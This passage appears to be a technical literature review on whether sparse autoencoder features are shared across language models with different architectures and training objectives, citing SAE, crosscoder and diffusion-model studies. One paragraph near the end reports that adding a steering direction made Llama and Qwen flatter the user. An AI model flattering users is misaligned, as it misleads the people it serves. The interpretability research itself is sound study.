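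## Sparse features shared by language models

Nearly all feature-level comparisons of language models keep the objective fixed at next-token prediction and vary something else, such as seed, size or architecture. They can show whether a shared objective, together with similar training text, is enough to give two models the same features. Only comparisons of models with different objectives can show whether a shared objective is necessary. Few such comparisons exist, and most have a serious confound.

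### From neurons to feature spaces

Before SAEs were common, researchers looked for counterparts among individual neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in random seed. Between 1 and 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same inputs. This could mean that models share few features even when they have the same objective, data and architecture, but superposition may also explain the low figure, since it can hide shared features from a comparison of neurons.

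Lan and colleagues compared SAE features instead. They paired the features of two models by activation correlation, filtered the pairs, and put each model's decoder vectors in a table, with paired features in matching rows. They then compared the tables using two measures that ignore rotation. *Singular value canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA) keeps the directions of greatest variance in each table and runs CCA on them, so a high score means that a linear map roughly relates the two arrangements of features. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) computes the distance between every two features within each model and measures how similarly the two models rank these distances. Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs to estimate the scores expected by chance.

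Middle layers matched best. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. RSA was lower, at 0.195, but still well above its chance score of 0.0004. This combination is roughly what one would expect from the linear-map argument, because a linear map can change the distances between features.

The filtering typically kept only about 20 per cent of pairs. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 7 per cent, and SVCCA was 0.3. Some sets of pairs had similar activity but very different geometry, with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 and an SVCCA of only 0.03.

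Groups of features with related meanings often had high SVCCA scores. Between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, 24 emotion features scored 0.83 and 126 calendar features scored 0.65, compared with 0.15 and 0.07 for shuffled pairs. Country features scored 0.72 in the Pythia models but only 0.39 in Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, where the score was not significantly better than shuffling.

A seed baseline for these numbers is hard to find. Two SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with different seeds had an average SVCCA of 0.376 at corresponding layers, well below the 0.70 between two different Gemma models. On a one-layer model trained on simple stories, two seeds scored 0.94. SAE quality probably explains much of this gap, because the Pythia SAEs in the seed test were trained on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public ones.

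Lan and colleagues also compared trained Pythia-70m with a copy whose weights were random except in the embedding layer, and found little similarity. Training therefore matters, but only comparing two untrained models would show how much similarity remains without it.

Lan and colleagues conclude only that models arrange some of their features in similar ways, even if the individual features differ and SAEs find them inconsistently. They call this *weak universality* and do not claim that models converge on a single set of true features.

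One of their comparisons does involve a slight change of objective. Google trained Gemma-1-2B by next-token prediction but Gemma-2-2B by distillation, which uses a larger model's next-token probabilities as the target instead of the actual next token. The two models' middle layers were still highly similar. This is weak evidence against the shared-objective view, because the two losses have nearly the same optimum if the larger model predicts well.

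### Transformers and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared two language models that differ mainly in architecture. Pythia-160M is a transformer, while Mamba-130M replaces attention with a running state that it updates at each token. Both learned next-token prediction on the Pile and use the same tokenizer. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer of both models, then ran a million tokens through them. They recorded each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature in any layer.

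That search covers about 590,000 candidates, so some correlation would turn up by chance. The average best correlation was 0.681 with Mamba's SAEs, compared with less than about 0.2 with random SAEs of the same size and sparsity. More than 55 per cent of Pythia's features had a match above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. Fewer than 15 per cent of neurons had a match above 0.4.

Two further comparisons make this study unusually informative. One uses a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model, and the other a second Pythia model trained with a different seed. The table gives the average best correlation for Pythia's features in each case, along with repeats of the experiment under other conditions:

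| Condition | Same Pythia model, new SAE seed | Second Pythia model | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 |
| Computer code as the test text | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.745 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 |

In the main experiment, retraining the model lowered the average correlation by 0.081, and changing the architecture lowered it by a further 0.044. For more than 60 per cent of Pythia's features, the correlations with Mamba and with the second Pythia model differed by less than 0.05. Sharing an architecture therefore explains little of the similarity between small language models. In the larger models every correlation was higher, but the gap due to architecture was slightly wider, at 0.055, so this one comparison is no evidence that scale removes it. RWKV, a hybrid of a transformer and a recurrent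 network, was less similar to Pythia than Mamba was, with average correlations of 0.61 in one direction and 0.49 in the other.

The closest matches tended to be the simplest features. Those with correlations near 1 usually responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. A pair of features for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83. The best match for a Pythia feature for kinds of intellectual work, such as treatises and biographies, was a Mamba feature for long words related to books, videos and events, with a correlation of only 0.36. Wang and colleagues suggest that two complex features may share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. If so, correlation understates how closely the models agree on such features.

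The single-token matches raise the opposite concern, that they may not result from training. Heap and colleagues found many single-token features in transformers with random weights, and both models here receive the same tokens. An untrained Mamba would control for this possibility, which the random SAEs do not address.

The similarity also extends to the *induction circuit*, a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences. If a language model has read "Harry Potter" earlier in a text, it tends to predict "Potter" when it reads "Harry" again. In transformers, the circuit uses two attention heads. One adds information about the preceding token to each token, so "Potter" includes information about "Harry". When "Harry" recurs, the other head uses this information to find "Potter" and copy it.

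To find the equivalent in Mamba, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a text and on an altered version, then replaced the activations along one path at a time with those from the altered run. The state at layer 17 mattered most. A small convolution there, which mixes neighbouring tokens, combines "Harry" and "Potter" and writes them into the state one token later than expected, at the word after "Potter". When "Harry" appears again, the model can retrieve them from the state. The two architectures therefore use much the same algorithm with different components. Next-token prediction rewards this algorithm in both because names and phrases often recur, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of repetitive text.

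Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) later made a similar comparison and reported even greater agreement, but on much weaker evidence. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, they compared Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They scored pairs of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. They concluded that 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features align strongly with a Pythia feature, counting any score above 0.35 as strong. They chose this threshold after seeing that all the scores lay between 0.23 and 0.41. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.35 means that each is active on about half of the tokens where the other is. Two unrelated features that were each active on 52 per cent of tokens would reach this score by chance, and the study has no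 random baseline to rule this out.

### One dictionary for four models

Matching separately trained dictionaries is subject to the instability of SAEs. *SharedSAE* avoids this by training one dictionary on four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. Training selects the active features using all four models jointly half the time, and using one randomly picked model the other half. This allows the dictionary to be used with any one of the models alone.

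The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much variance as separate SAEs did. When 128 features were selected independently for each of the four models on the same piece of text, about 59 were common to all four. Training rewards this overlap, as the researchers acknowledge, so it does not show that dictionaries trained separately for each model would be the same.

A test with a held-out model is more convincing because that model had no influence on what the features were. The researchers built a dictionary from three of the models, froze it, and fitted only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. Even when the first three models determined which features were active, the fourth model's reconstruction explained 94 to 96 per cent as much variance as its own SAE did. In Dhimoila and colleagues' terms, this is good evidence of translation but weaker evidence of concept consistency, because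 the new decoder could give each feature whatever direction worked best.

Features matched less closely in function than in meaning. The researchers scored how well each feature's inputs, and its effects on the output, fitted its role. Across pairs of models, these scores correlated at 0.52 for inputs and 0.48 for outputs, so two models may detect the same property but use it differently.

### Diffusion language models

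Masked diffusion models offer a larger change of objective. If t is the probability of hiding each token, the loss is

(1/t) × sum over hidden tokens of −log p(token | visible tokens)

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two next-token models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. All the SAEs had about 16,000 features and were trained on the same text. For the diffusion models, the researchers trained separate SAEs on hidden and visible positions.

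In the early layers of Dream, a diffusion model, replacing the activations with a very sparse SAE reconstruction sometimes improved the model's predictions. This effect was absent or much weaker in Qwen2.5. Features from diffusion models were also often better for steering. On a score that combines the strength of the intended concept with fluency, Dream's best SAE reached 0.38 at the deepest layer tested, while Qwen2.5's reached −0.02. Part of this advantage may come from the steering procedure, since a diffusion model revises the whole text over 30 steps and the researchers could intervene at each one.

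None of these results shows how many features the models share, because two SAEs could score equally well on every test and have no features in common. *DLM-Scope* compares how accurately SAEs reconstruct each model's activations and how useful their features are, but it does not match the features of a diffusion model with those of a next-token model.

Matching the features of Dream and Qwen2.5 would not settle the question either, because Dream started from a pretrained next-token model (*Dream 7B*, 2025), which *DiffRetriever* (2026) identifies as Qwen2.5. Dream's developers also kept that model's method of using the vector at each position to predict the token at the next position, so that diffusion training would disturb the existing representations as little as possible.

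*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) measured how similar different tokens' vectors are at each layer. Dream, which was initialised from Qwen2.5, had a profile close to that model's, including a strong bias towards recent tokens. LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, had a different profile, with similarities above 0.95 in its early layers and little bias towards recent tokens. These profiles do not identify features, but they suggest that any features Dream and Qwen2.5 share would mostly be ones that Dream kept from Qwen2.5 despite the change of objective.

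LLaDA and Llama 3 are a better pair for testing whether models trained independently on different objectives learn the same features. They also differ in training data and vocabulary, so a high feature overlap would be more informative than a low one, which could have causes other than the objective.

The two objectives coincide on some inputs. If a diffusion model is given the start of a text and everything after it is hidden, its best prediction for the first hidden token is also the best next-token prediction. Two ideal models with the same vocabulary would then give the same probabilities, and by the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, a linear map should relate their final representations on those inputs. When the diffusion model is also given later words, the best predictions differ and the theorem no longer applies. If feature overlap depends on shared predictions, it should be greater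 when later words are hidden than when they are visible.

Suitable models for this test may already exist. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) describes SAEs for four diffusion models, two of which, MDLM and SEDD, use GPT-2's tokenizer. Researchers could compare activations to match features from MDLM and SEDD with those of a next-token model trained on the same text.

### Base and fine-tuned models

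Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further, first on example answers and then often with rewards for whole answers. Comparing the model before and after this training shows what a later objective adds and what it leaves unchanged.

Instruction tuning leaves most features unchanged. Lan and colleagues found an SVCCA score of 0.84 between Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version. About half of the feature pairs remained after filtering, compared with 10 to 30 per cent for separately trained models. *SharedSAE*'s frozen dictionary, built only from base models, described Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as well as that model's own SAE did.

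In a stricter test, reported in *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues applied an SAE trained on the base version of Dream to the instruction-tuned version without retraining. From layer 1 to layer 23, it worked almost as well as an SAE trained on the tuned model. At layer 27, the deepest tested, it damaged the model's predictions much more. Similarly, in image models, training objectives make the most difference near the output.

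Crosscoders can identify the features that fine-tuning adds, but their joint loss favours shared features, so they can miss new ones. The sparsity penalty in early crosscoders could also make shared features look new. That penalty grows with the length of a feature's decoder vector in each model. If the base model uses a feature only weakly, shrinking its vector to zero may reduce the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error, and the feature then appears to belong only to the tuned model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports many such errors in a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. A crosscoder with a BatchTopK constraint in place of the penalty made fewer of them. The features it found only in the chat model included ones for false information, personal questions and several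 kinds of refusal. These plausibly come from the fine-tuning objective, since deciding whether to answer a request is of little use for a base model's training objective.

Later training may also explain some differences between separately developed assistants. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in Qwen3-8B that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for claims of American superiority. In another comparison, GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The developers' choices of data and desired answers are more likely causes than next-token prediction alone, which all these models learned by. The comparisons do not separate the effects of these two choices.

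Other behaviours involved features that Llama and Qwen share. Jiralerspong and Bricken had found, without the crosscoder, a direction that makes Llama flatter the user. They used the shared features to translate it into Qwen's space, and adding the translated direction made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way.

A fine-tuned model starts with its base model's features, as Dream does with Qwen2.5's, and further training may not remove them. A high overlap between the two models is therefore not evidence that their objectives independently produce the same features. New features in the tuned model are more informative, because the later objective or its data must have produced them.

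### Encoders and decoders trained on the same data

A cleaner test would use two models that start from random weights and learn from the same text with different objectives. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduces the Ettin models, which nearly meet these conditions. Each pair consists of an encoder, trained like BERT to predict hidden tokens, and a decoder, trained to predict the next token. The two have the same size, training data and basic design, and the pairs range from 17 million to a billion parameters. No one seems to have compared their sparse features yet.

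The suite also includes models that switched objective partway. These results are for the versions with 400 million parameters, on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and on a set of generation tasks:

| Training | MNLI | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction (encoder) | 91.3 | 48.2 |
| Next-token prediction (decoder) | 88.2 | 53.1 |
| Next-token, then masked prediction | 87.6 | 48.4 |
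| Masked, then next-token prediction | 89.4 | 49.1 |

Neither switched model caught up with the one trained only on its final objective. The first objective may have had a lasting effect, or the second phase may have been too short. Feature dictionaries could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether a switched model's features are closer to those it had before the switch or to those of the model trained only on the final objective.

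For the main comparison, researchers would train identical SAEs on an encoder and its paired decoder and match the features by activation. The baseline would be two decoders that differ only in seed. Someone would have to train these, although the smallest sizes should take little compute. If the objective matters, the encoder and decoder should share fewer features than the two decoders do, especially in late layers. If representations converge regardless of the objective, that gap should close as the models grow from 17 million to a billion parameters.

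An encoder would still use the words on both sides of each token and a decoder only those before it, so some features could differ simply because the models have different information. In "the bank of the river", only the encoder can use "river" when representing "bank". Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing the models at the end of a passage and hiding the last token from the encoder, so that both models must predict it from the same preceding words. Any gap beyond the seed baseline would then be much harder to attribute to the data, the architecture or the available context.
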